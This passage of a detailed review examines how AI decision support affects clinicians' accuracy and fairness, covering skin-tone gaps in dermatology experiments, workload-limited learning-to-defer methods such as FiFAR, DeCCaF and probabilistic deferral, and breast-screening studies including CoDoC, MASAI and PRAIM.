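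Setting a separate threshold for each group, as one version of Madras and colleagues' method does, would solve the problem in this example. The 2026 comparison did not include that remedy, and few other researchers have tested it. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, found 267 papers that tried to reduce bias, and 19 of them adjusted thresholds by group.

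### The skin-tone experiment

Experiments with clinicians are rarer still. Liu and colleagues reviewed 467 studies of fairness in clinical AI, all of which used retrospective data. Clinicians took part in 33 of them, checking the model's output in 16 and giving feedback to improve it in five. Only 12 studies, under 3% of the total, were experiments on how clinicians make decisions with AI support.

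Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest experiments of this kind, reported in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians, along with some trainees and other doctors, from 39 countries. The main analysis uses the first ten answers from each of the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who passed an attention check and finished the task.

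The physicians diagnosed photographs from a set of 364 showing 46 skin diseases. About a third of the photographs showed dark skin (types 5 and 6 on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale). For each photograph, a physician typed up to three diagnoses. If the AI's suggestion differed from these, the website showed it, and the physician could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to the list or ignore it. They then saw the correct answer.

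Groh and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to one of two AIs. The first was a neural network that classified 47% of the images correctly. To simulate a better future system, the researchers created the second by replacing 65% of the network's wrong answers with right ones, which raised its accuracy to 84%. Neither AI's accuracy differed much between dark and light skin. On the eight diseases that made up most of the test, the original network was right on 58% of images of dark skin and 56% of images of light skin.

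| | Dermatologists | Primary-care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the first three, without AI | 38% | 19% |
| Correct leading diagnosis, without AI | 27% | 14% |
| Gap between light and dark skin in leading diagnosis, without AI | 5 points | 3 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis on the eight main diseases, before and after help from the 47% AI | 27%, then 36% | 13%, then 22% |
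| Change in the gap with the 47% AI | No significant increase | 5 points wider |

When any of a physician's first three diagnoses could count as correct, accuracy was three percentage points lower on dark skin than on light for dermatologists and four points lower for primary-care physicians, though the dermatologists' gap was not statistically significant. Given the mix of images, that works out to roughly 39% on light skin and 36% on dark for dermatologists, and 20% and 16% for primary-care physicians.

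Northwestern University's *Racial bias exists in photo-based medical diagnosis despite AI help* (2024) reports that the AI improved accuracy for all skin tones. But the generalists gained about five points less on dark skin, which widened the gap in the accuracy of their leading diagnoses from about three points to about eight.

The contrast between specialists and generalists is less firm than it looks in the table. A significant change in one group and none in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Groh and colleagues tested the difference directly. On dark skin, the AI helped specialists four points more than it helped generalists for the leading diagnosis, which could easily be chance (P = 0.227). When any diagnosis on the list counted, including an accepted suggestion, the difference was eight points and statistically significant (P = 0.034).

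### How a model without a gap can widen the physician's

A physician's accuracy with AI help depends on how often the AI is right and on what the physician does with its suggestions. Write a for the AI's accuracy in a group of patients, p for the physician's accuracy on the cases the AI gets right, and q for the physician's accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. The physician's accuracy in that group is then

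a · p + (1 − a) · q

Testing the AI alone measures only a. The figures below are invented, and a is 60% in both groups:

| Out of 100 images | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right without AI | 15 | 12 |
| AI right | 60 | 60 |
| AI right and physician right | 24 | 15 |
| AI wrong and physician right | 2 | 2 |
| Physician right with AI, in total | 26 | 17 |

The gap grows from three points to nine because p is 40% on light skin and 25% on dark.

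Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompts generalists to consider diagnoses they can't rule out, and that generalists know less about what to rule out on dark skin. But accepting wrong suggestions can explain at most part of the wider gap. Physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. The generalists' gap also widened by five points when any diagnosis on the list counted, a measure on which adding a wrong diagnosis cannot lower the score. Correct suggestions must therefore have helped them less on dark skin. Perhaps they accepted fewer of those suggestions there, or the AI was more often right on images they had already diagnosed.

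Lack of experience with dark skin probably explains part of the accuracy gap. Without AI, primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light, compared with four points for primary-care physicians as a whole. The same software could therefore have different effects in clinics with different patients.

The screen layout also affected accuracy. Half the physicians saw the button for adopting the AI's suggestion as the leading diagnosis at the top of the options, and half at the bottom. Placing it at the bottom lowered the accuracy of leading diagnoses by 12 percentage points among dermatologists and seven among primary-care physicians, about as much as the 47%-accurate AI had added.

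The generalists could also defer by saying they would refer a patient to a dermatologist. They did so in 28% of cases, and 4.4 percentage points more often for patients with dark skin. These referrals may compensate for some of their errors, but a test that scores only the diagnosis would not measure that. But for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially fatal cancer, both specialists and generalists were more likely to say they would order a biopsy when the patient had light skin.

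### Whether the result carries over to a clinic

The experiment is fairly good evidence that a model can have almost no gap between groups while the physicians who use it still end up with a larger one. A single good counterexample is enough to show that the model's gap does not predict the physicians' gap, but it can't show how often the two differ in practice or by how much.

Unlike in a normal consultation, physicians had only one photograph and could not ask about symptoms, examine the patient or change the lighting, which helps to explain why even specialists named the disease in only 38% of cases. The generalists received $5 each for taking part, and no patient's care depended on their answers. The mix of diseases was also artificial, with 48 images of cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, which affects fewer than one person in 10,000, and 31 of atopic dermatitis, which affects more than one in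 40. Three dermatologists checked the labels by eye, without biopsies, although dermatologists often disagree about such images.

The photographs of light and dark skin also came from different patients, so part of the gap without AI assistance could arise because one set was harder to diagnose. This is less of a problem for the change in the gap, because physicians diagnosed the same images before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. But no group of physicians took a second look without AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggestion from that of reconsidering.

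Evidence on the unassisted gap is also thin. The review *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, July 2026) screened 3,724 articles and found 16 that compared the accuracy of physicians or medical students on light skin and skin of colour.

The closest study to a replication suggests the opposite. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 153 primary-care physicians 12 skin images each, concentrating on four diseases for which Groh and colleagues had found large gaps. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it. Their skin-tone gap fell from 4.6 points to 2.9 with AI.

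| | Groh and colleagues, 47% AI | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI's suggestions | 47% | About 79% |
| The model's own skin-tone gap | 2 points, in favour of dark skin | 5.6 points |
| Generalists' gap without AI | 3 points | 4.6 points |
| Generalists' gap with AI | About 8 points | 2.9 points |

Neither gap that Xu and colleagues found among physicians was statistically significant (P = 0.069 without AI and P = 0.248 with it), so the decrease may be due to chance. They also tested how well 623 members of the public could tell melanoma from harmless moles. The gap in this group fell from 3.3 points, which was significant, to 1.7, which was not. As with Groh and colleagues' specialists and generalists, this difference in significance does not establish that the gap changed, and the margins of error overlap widely.

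If the decrease is real, the effect on the physicians' gap ran in opposite directions in the two studies, and in both the model's own gap was a poor guide to that effect. The physicians' gap widened with the model that had the smaller gap and narrowed with the other. This comparison is rough, because Xu and colleagues chose images so that the AI would be right about equally often for every participant, and the physicians may have faced a different gap from the one measured in the model's own tests.

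Xu and colleagues think that the AI's accuracy determines whether disparities shrink or grow, pointing out that in Groh and colleagues' experiment, generalists' disparities fell with the 84% accurate AI and grew with the 47% accurate one. The formula above makes this plausible. As a approaches 1, the physician's accuracy approaches p, so the gap nearly disappears if physicians accept nearly all correct suggestions in both groups. But if they still accept fewer on dark skin, even a perfect AI leaves a gap. Because Groh and colleagues assigned the two AIs at random, their comparison is better evidence than one between studies with different images and diseases. However, their 84% accurate AI was artificial, with its errors corrected at random, and a real system's remaining errors may cluster in particular diseases or patients.

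A different design could remove the doubt about harder photographs. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman. The physicians answered questions about risk and treatment, received advice from GPT-4 and then answered again. Actors can present the same symptoms in both versions, which isn't possible with photographs of different people's skin. But with a single case and 50 physicians, only a large difference between the groups would be detectable, and a film of an actor can't test whether a physician recognizes a rash on dark skin.

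## Limits on expert workload: the FiFAR benchmark

None of the fairness experiments limited how many cases the system could send to one person. The most detailed public test of such limits comes from bank fraud detection. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulated a team of 50 fraud analysts and set how many cases each could review in a given period.

Most of these researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Banks commonly let software screen transactions and raise alerts, which a team of analysts then reviews. The researchers also chose fraud detection because medical data was lacking. To test a rejector that chooses among named readers, researchers need many past answers from each reader, and every reader's answer on every test case, because the rejector may choose any of them. Alves and colleagues found only two suitable public datasets of real decisions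 and considered both too small: the tweets that Keswani and colleagues had used, and a set of 4,374 chest X-rays with 22 radiologists. Each radiologist also read only some of the X-rays, with little overlap, as Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*.

FiFAR starts from a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, modeled on real, anonymized ones. About 1.1% are fraudulent. A false positive means refusing a genuine customer, who may then have no account or access to credit. Models trained on these data produce more false positives for customers aged 50 and over, so Alves and colleagues measure fairness by age.

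### How the simulated analysts make mistakes

If a simulated expert errs at random at a fixed rate, a rejector can learn nothing about that expert except the rate. FiFAR's analysts are more likely to err on some applications than on others. Each analyst has a set of weights w for the features of an application, x, and a weight w_M for M, a rescaled version of the software's fraud score. Together these give a single number for each application:

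s = (w·x + w_M·M) / √(w·w + w_M²)

The analyst's chances of the two kinds of error are then

P(refuses a genuine customer) = σ(β₀ − α·s)

P(accepts a fraudster) = σ(β₁ + α·s)

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) turns any number into a probability. β₀ and β₁ set the analyst's basic error rates, and α sets how much they vary from case to case.

An analyst with β₀ = −3, β₁ = −1 and α = 1 has a 12% chance of error on an application that looks suspicious to them (s = −1), whether the customer is genuine or a fraudster. If the application looks innocent (s = 1), the analyst refuses a genuine customer only 2% of the time but accepts a fraudster 50% of the time. A rejector could learn to send such applications to an analyst with different weights.

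Alves and colleagues created four kinds of analyst with similar overall error rates. Standard analysts rely on the software's score and about twelve features, and are on average as unfair to older customers as the software. Unfair analysts refuse genuine older customers more often. Model-agreeing analysts follow the software's score closely, and sparse analysts use few features. Some of the analysts are less accurate than the software.

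### Capacity by analyst and by batch

FiFAR divides the applications into batches, each representing a period such as a working day. In its capacity table H, the entry H(b, j) is the number of cases that analyst j can review in batch b. Limits by batch are stricter than a monthly total, which would allow a month's work to arrive on one day.

Alves and colleagues varied the batch size (250 or 5,000 cases), the share of cases the team could review (20% or 50%), the share of analysts who were absent (none or half), and whether analysts had equal capacities or capacities that varied around the average. A team of 50 analysts could review one case each in a batch of 250 at 20%, and 50 each in a batch of 5,000 at 50%. Combining these settings with different kinds of analyst and random draws gave 300 test scenarios.

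A radiology department could use the same table, with shifts as batches and a capacity of zero for anyone on leave. It would need to change the units, because FiFAR counts every case equally and a CT scan may take far longer to read than a chest X-ray. It would also need to decide how long a scan can wait for a batch to fill. FiFAR doesn't model fatigue, so the simulated analysts' error rates stay the same no matter how many cases they review.

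### Assigning a whole batch at once

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* presents DeCCaF, a companion method that can be trained with only one expert's answer per case, which is usually all a bank or hospital has.

DeCCaF first trains a classifier to estimate how likely an application is to be fraudulent, which also gives the chance that the classifier's own answer is right. It then trains a single model of the whole team, which estimates the chance that a given analyst would get a given case right. Sharing one model across the team helps when there are few past decisions from each analyst. Training gives more weight to more serious errors in both models.

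The last step is to assign the batch. Write p(i, a) for the estimated chance that decision-maker a, either the AI or a human, gets case i right. Let A(i, a) be 1 if a receives case i and 0 otherwise. The assignment problem is to

maximize Σᵢ Σₐ p(i, a) · A(i, a)

subject to

Σₐ A(i, a) = 1 for every case i

Σᵢ A(i, a) ≤ H(a) for every human a

The first condition gives each case exactly one decision-maker, and the second keeps everyone within capacity. DeCCaF uses a general-purpose solver for the problem, and running it for more than 60 seconds per batch brought no significant improvement.

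Suppose six films arrive, and Dr A and Dr B each have time for two. The AI can take any number. The percentages are invented estimates of each one's chance of being right:

| Film | AI | Dr A | Dr B | Best reader, ignoring capacity | One at a time, within capacity | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 94% | A | A | AI |
| 2 | 70% | 96% | 92% | A | A | B |
| 3 | 60% | 92% | 88% | A | B | B |
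| 4 | 88% | 93% | 75% | A | AI | AI |
| 5 | 65% | 95% | 70% | A | B | A |
| 6 | 60% | 90% | 65% | A | AI | A |
| Expected right answers | | | | 5.61 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

Dr A is the best choice for every film, so case-by-case deferral sends her all six, though she can read only two. If the system goes through the films in order and assigns each to the best reader still available, she reads films 1 and 2, which Dr B reads almost as well. Whole-batch assignment saves her for films 5 and 6, which she reads far better than Dr B or the AI. It also leaves film 1 to the AI, although both doctors would read it slightly better.

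### Whether batch assignment lowers costs

The DeCCaF experiments used nine simulated analysts and a classifier to review alerts from a separate screening model. The team set the screening model to flag either 5% or 15% of genuine applications, and tried three costs for a false alarm relative to a missed fraud. The figures below are average costs per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud costing 1:

| Genuine applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Case by case | DeCCaF |
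|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF significantly outperformed the other methods in five of the six scenarios, and the result in the first scenario was inconclusive. The reported average saving of 8.4% seems to be relative to the case-by-case method, since the saving over random assignment averages nearly 13%.

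These savings can't all be due to assigning the batch as a whole, because the case-by-case method also uses a separate model for each analyst. The test also artificially limited the classifier to about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, although software could handle any number. The training data came from alerts assigned at random, whereas a hospital may have always sent its hardest films to its best radiologist. Her record may then look worse than her colleagues', and a model trained on it could underrate her. DeCCaF could create the same problem by giving her the hardest cases, so its developers suggest periodically assigning everyone some cases at random.

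FiFAR gives a cleaner comparison because its case-by-case and whole-batch methods use the same estimates of each analyst's errors. In all three methods below, the software refuses the top-scoring 5% of each batch, analysts review the next-highest-scoring cases until they reach capacity, and the bank accepts the rest. The table shows total costs for batches of 5,000 when analysts could review half of each batch and none were absent. Using the software alone gave a total cost of 918.

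| Analysts | Random assignment | Case by case | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Model-agreeing | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Sparse | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Unfair | 712 | 712 | 682 |

Whole-batch assignment beat case-by-case assignment for every team except the standard one, but random assignment beat both for teams of standard or mixed analysts. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate which analysts would miss them, and that the other three kinds of analyst were easier to model. An optimizer working from poor estimates can do worse than random assignment because it sends cases to the people whose skill it has most overestimated. Screening carries the same risk because disease is rare.

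More reviewing didn't always help either. With mixed analysts and random assignment, raising the share of cases they could review from 20% to 50% lowered the cost only from 752 to 750. The extra cases had lower fraud scores, so there was probably little fraud left to catch.

### Predictive equality and exaggerated bias

Alves and colleagues measure fairness with predictive equality, which is the lower of the two age groups' false positive rates divided by the higher. A value of 1 means that genuine customers in both groups face the same risk of refusal. The software alone scored 0.33, so one group's risk was about three times the other's.

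The unfair analysts had the lowest costs in the table above but the worst predictive equality, at 0.20 with random assignment and 0.24 with whole-batch assignment. A bank that compared teams on cost alone would choose the one that treated older customers worst. Whole-batch assignment improved predictive equality for every team except the model-agreeing one, even though fairness was not part of its objective. Alves and colleagues attribute this to their model having learned that analysts wrongly refuse older customers more often than younger ones.

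Predictive equality is a ratio, so it does not show the size of the gap between groups. False positive rates of 1% and 3% give a score of 0.33, as do rates of 10% and 30%. The score can also improve when results get worse for one group. If the rates are 4% and 12%, raising the lower one to 8% doubles the score to 0.67. The measure also leaves out missed cases, which are usually the more serious error in diagnosis. A medical version would need to compare false negative rates too, as the fairness penalty of Madras and colleagues does.

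Alves and colleagues warn that their simulated analysts may exaggerate bias. In the error formula, raising the value of a feature always pushes an analyst's error rate in the same direction. If the feature is correlated with age, giving it more weight can unintentionally make the analyst more biased against older customers. Real analysts might ignore the feature in most cases or correct for it. The researchers recommend checking each simulated analyst's predictive equality. They also say that simulated experts cannot replace people, and that researchers should use real experts' decisions whenever they are available. A system for actual use must, in their view, learn from real decisions. Researchers can use FiFAR to show that a method fails under a particular workload, but the size of any saving or fairness gap depends on the errors that FiFAR's makers programmed.

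### Workload limits with real pathologists

Nguyen and colleagues tested workload control on real experts' answers. They argue that deferral is unfair to radiologists on fixed salaries, because the most accurate ones get more work for the same pay.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, probabilistic learning to defer, also handles missing expert answers. It alternates between two steps. The first estimates the missing answers and who should decide each training case, then changes these assignments as little as possible to bring everyone's average share of cases between a lower and an upper limit. The second retrains the classifier, the component that routes cases and the models of the experts. Setting limits directly avoids finding the right penalty by trial and error. When they used a penalty to aim for 20% coverage on everyday photographs, a weight of 1 gave no coverage, a weight of 50 gave complete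 coverage, and searching between the two didn't work.

The medical datasets were chest X-rays with one radiologist's answers, and 6,160 images of colon tissue that three pathologists had each sorted into four categories. With a single reader, the X-rays couldn't test how to share work among colleagues, but the colon images could. Half of each pathologist's answers were missing in training, and the AI decided about a quarter of the test images:

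| | No limits on shares | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1 (91% accurate) | 17% | 26% |
| Pathologist 2 (87% accurate) | 12% | 23% |
| Pathologist 3 (99% accurate) | 46% | 26% |
| Accuracy of the whole system | 97.4% | 96.4% |

The error rate rose from 2.6% to 3.6%, or about 23 more wrong answers on the 2,139 test images, but Nguyen and colleagues consider this loss small and recommend sharing the work evenly. The true loss is uncertain because the reference standard was the three pathologists' majority vote, which may overstate the third pathologist's accuracy and so exaggerate the harm of relying on him less.

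Balanced workloads can also improve accuracy, as they did on images of mouse bone with eight annotators. Without workload limits, the system favoured the annotator who had scored best in training, but that annotator was not the best on the test images.

In AlphaGalileo's *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy*, a press release about this work, Carneiro mentions a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. Carneiro says, "Our system prevents this." The method stops one person from receiving most of the work, but it limits each person's share of the cases, not the number. If each of three readers gets a quarter of the cases, a day with 648 cases still brings each of them 162. A department would also need a limit like FiFAR's on the number of cases each person receives per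 batch.

### Asking experts fewer questions in training

Collecting expert answers to train a system also takes clinicians' time. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of answers needed for training but doesn't limit workload once the system is in use. For each training case, its algorithm picks one expert at random and compares all the routing rules that still fit the data reasonably well. The more these rules differ on using that expert for that case, the more likely the algorithm is to request the expert's answer.

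On ten general-purpose datasets, this approach matched the accuracy of a standard method that asks every expert about every case. It needed 35–40% as many expert answers on datasets with two classes, and under 30% on those with more. Part of this reduction comes from asking at most one expert per case, which by itself halves the number of answers when there are two experts. The simulated experts also suited routing, because each was always right on one class and guessed on the others. Radiologists' strengths overlap much more.

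### Assigning cases as they arrive

Whole-batch assignment makes some patients wait while the batch fills. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show how to assign each case as it arrives. They give every decision-maker a target share of the long-run workload and prove that the best policy subtracts a fixed charge from each decision-maker's expected accuracy on a case, then assigns the case to whoever has the highest result. This works like the constant charge c in the basic deferral rule, except that each decision-maker has a separate charge.

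In the six-film example, subtracting 20 percentage points from Dr A's scores, 10 from Dr B's and nothing from the AI's gives the same result as assigning the whole batch at once. On film 3, the AI scores 60, Dr A 92 − 20 = 72 and Dr B 88 − 10 = 78, so Dr B reads it. Once the deductions are known, the system can decide on each film without seeing the others.

Neither the prices nor the accuracies are known at the start, so the system learns both as it works. It keeps a running count for each decision-maker, which rises when that person receives a case and falls slowly otherwise. The price is a multiple of this count. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, this method produced fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares, and assigning cases in small batches could reduce errors further. In a test on bank-marketing data, batches of intermediate size had the lowest error, because smaller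 ones made it hard to keep to the target shares and larger ones delayed learning.

The medical test used images of lymph-node tissue and two classifiers trained at different hospitals, but no clinicians took part. The method also assumes that the system learns the right answer immediately after each decision, while a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy or years for follow-up. Because the method controls long-run shares of cases, a radiologist could still receive too many films one morning and too few the next.

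## Deferral in breast screening: CoDoC and the screening trials

Tests of deferral have come closest to clinical practice in breast screening. Many screening programmes already have rules for passing a mammogram from one reader to another, and researchers can check the readers' decisions against later cancer diagnoses.

### Double reading and arbitration

In much of Europe, two readers examine each woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for further tests. In England, disagreements go to arbitration. In Germany, if either reader suspects cancer, both readers and a head radiologist review the case at a consensus conference. In the United States, a single reader usually decides. Nearly all the women are healthy, so readers spend most of their time on mammograms that show no cancer.

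Software can replace one of the two readers, or act as a third reader whose flagged mammograms also go to the consensus meeting. It can choose which mammograms need two readers and which need only one, or mark suspicious areas for a reader to check. In all these arrangements a person sees every mammogram, so coverage is zero. Software can also clear or recall some women on its own.

### How often two readers disagree

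*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisions of 192 readers on 401,682 women screened between 2012 and 2014. It included only mammograms that two readers had judged without knowing each other's decision.

| | First screen | Later screens |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 86,287 | 315,395 |
| Both readers wanted a recall | 5,179 | 7,488 |
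| Only one reader wanted a recall | 5,542 | 8,720 |
| Neither wanted a recall | 75,566 | 299,187 |
| Agreement | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gwet's coefficient | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The two readers usually agree because most mammograms are easy to clear. When at least one reader wanted a recall, the two disagreed slightly more than half the time.

Readers agreed more often at later screens, where they could compare the new mammogram with earlier ones, yet kappa hardly changed. They recalled a smaller share of women at later screens, which raised the agreement expected by chance from 83% to 93% and cancelled out the improvement. Gwet's coefficient has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of women the readers recall. This estimate is 17% at first screens and 7% at later ones, so the coefficient rises with the raw agreement.

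The choice of agreement measure can reverse a comparison. At later screens, readers agreed on 90% of women who had cancer then or by the next screen, and on 97% of the others. Yet kappa was 0.80 for the women with cancer and 0.51 for the others. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which was 50% for the women with cancer, because readers recalled about half of them, and 94% for the others. Kappa could similarly mislead anyone comparing disagreement between patient groups with different cancer rates. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening.

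Of the 6,856 women who had cancer at the screen or by the next one, 680 had exactly one reader who wanted to recall them. For these women, early diagnosis could depend on who read the mammogram and how the arbitrator decided, although some of the cancers may not have been visible yet.

### How CoDoC chooses what to defer

Google researchers designed CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to decide when to accept an AI's answer on a mammogram and when to send the mammogram to the usual readers. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works with a finished AI that its users can't modify. The AI can still answer every case if staff are absent, which avoids one of Leitão and colleagues' objections to joint training.

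For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate what deferral would gain or lose at each score z. Let λ be the weight on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity, the share of healthy women whom the system correctly clears. Where the AI would clear the woman, the gain from deferring is

λ · P(z, reader recalls | cancer) − (1 − λ) · P(z, reader recalls | healthy)

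Where the AI would recall her, it is

(1 − λ) · P(z, reader clears | healthy) − λ · P(z, reader clears | cancer)

CoDoC defers wherever the gain is positive. The figures below are invented, with a missed cancer counting as much as 20 false alarms:

| AI score | AI's decision | AI errors the reader would correct | Errors the reader would introduce | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | Clear | 1 missed cancer | 150 false alarms | AI |
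| 0.2–0.6 | Clear | 6 missed cancers | 60 false alarms | Defer |
| 0.6–0.9 | Recall | 120 false alarms | 3 missed cancers | Defer |
| 0.9–1 | Recall | 10 false alarms | 4 missed cancers | AI |

With few cancers to learn from, many different score ranges can fit the past cases equally well, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. With plenty of data, smoothing performed almost the same as searching directly for the best cut-offs, but it did better on an American dataset with only 26 cancers available for tuning.

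### What CoDoC achieved on past cases

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with the decisions that readers had made at the time:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
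| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it achieved complementarity, outperforming both the AI alone and the readers alone. It also cut reading by two-thirds, and recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in their 2022 preprint imply a reduction closer to 20%.

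They also describe deferral to the first reader as more accurate than double reading. This claim is harder to accept, because deferral's sensitivity was about three percentage points lower. They treated a loss of up to five points as acceptable in their statistical test. This margin is very generous for specificity, because double reading gave a false alarm to 3.9% of healthy women, and a system could more than double that rate and still pass.

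CoDoC uses only the AI's score, so it can't distinguish between two images with the same score, even if a radiologist would find one of them much easier. In a test on tuberculosis, researchers applied CoDoC to five commercial AIs that had read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It improved on three of them but not on the two most accurate. To find out whether better score ranges would have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten ranges and fitted them to the test data itself. Even then, CoDoC barely outperformed those two AIs, so no rule based on their scores alone could have improved on them much.

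Dvijotham and colleagues compared patient groups only by age and breast density. Among women over 70, the AI gave more false alarms than the first reader, and CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases without using their age as an input. This recovered much of the lost specificity, though the first reader alone still did better. The researchers call their evidence on differences between groups preliminary.

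Their data are less useful for studying disagreement, because the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. CoDoC also treats readers as interchangeable. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader it had not learned from, which is reassuring for a hospital with new staff. But it doesn't limit how many cases each reader receives.

All these results are retrospective. The readers had worked through ordinary lists of mammograms, from which software had not removed the clearest cases. Cancer would be more common among the deferred mammograms, which might change how readily a reader recalls a woman.

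### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a more cautious arrangement on real patients. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the AI's marks of suspicious areas only at the end of their reading. They were also told to recall women whose mammograms scored in about the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In either arm, radiologists could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

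| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the increase in recalls was not statistically significant. Because every mammogram still had at least one reader, AI support could not have reduced the work by much more than half.

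The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screen and the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.41). The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. They meet the trial's target of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, which is good evidence that dropping most second readings did no serious harm.

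Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI-supported screening, which found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screen. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Screening can't distinguish these harmless cancers from the dangerous ones, and detecting either kind raises measured sensitivity.

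The higher sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. But among women aged 60 and over, false alarms were more common with AI than without it. Hernström and colleagues could not compare ethnic groups because Swedish clinics don't routinely record race or ethnicity, although up to 35% of the women eligible for screening have an immigrant background.

MASAI also provides little information on disagreement between readers. Only 7% of the mammograms in the AI arm scored high enough for double reading, so there was usually no second opinion to compare. Radiologists often disagreed with the AI, however, and recalled only 39% of the women it had placed in the highest-risk group. The trial had no arm in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

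### PRAIM: a normal tag and a safety net

The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the mammograms. The AI classified 57% of mammograms as clearly unsuspicious and tagged them as normal. If a radiologist cleared one of the most suspicious 1.5%, the software's "safety net" displayed a warning and showed the suspicious area. The AI neither tagged the rest nor issued warnings for them. Two radiologists still read every mammogram.

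The radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use the AI software. Some used it for mammograms the AI had tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the others, partly because the AI software initially lacked a convenient zoom. This made the cases read with and without the AI software hard to compare, so Eisemann and colleagues changed their planned analysis and weighted the cases to balance the two groups by team of readers and by whether the mammogram had a normal tag.

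| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

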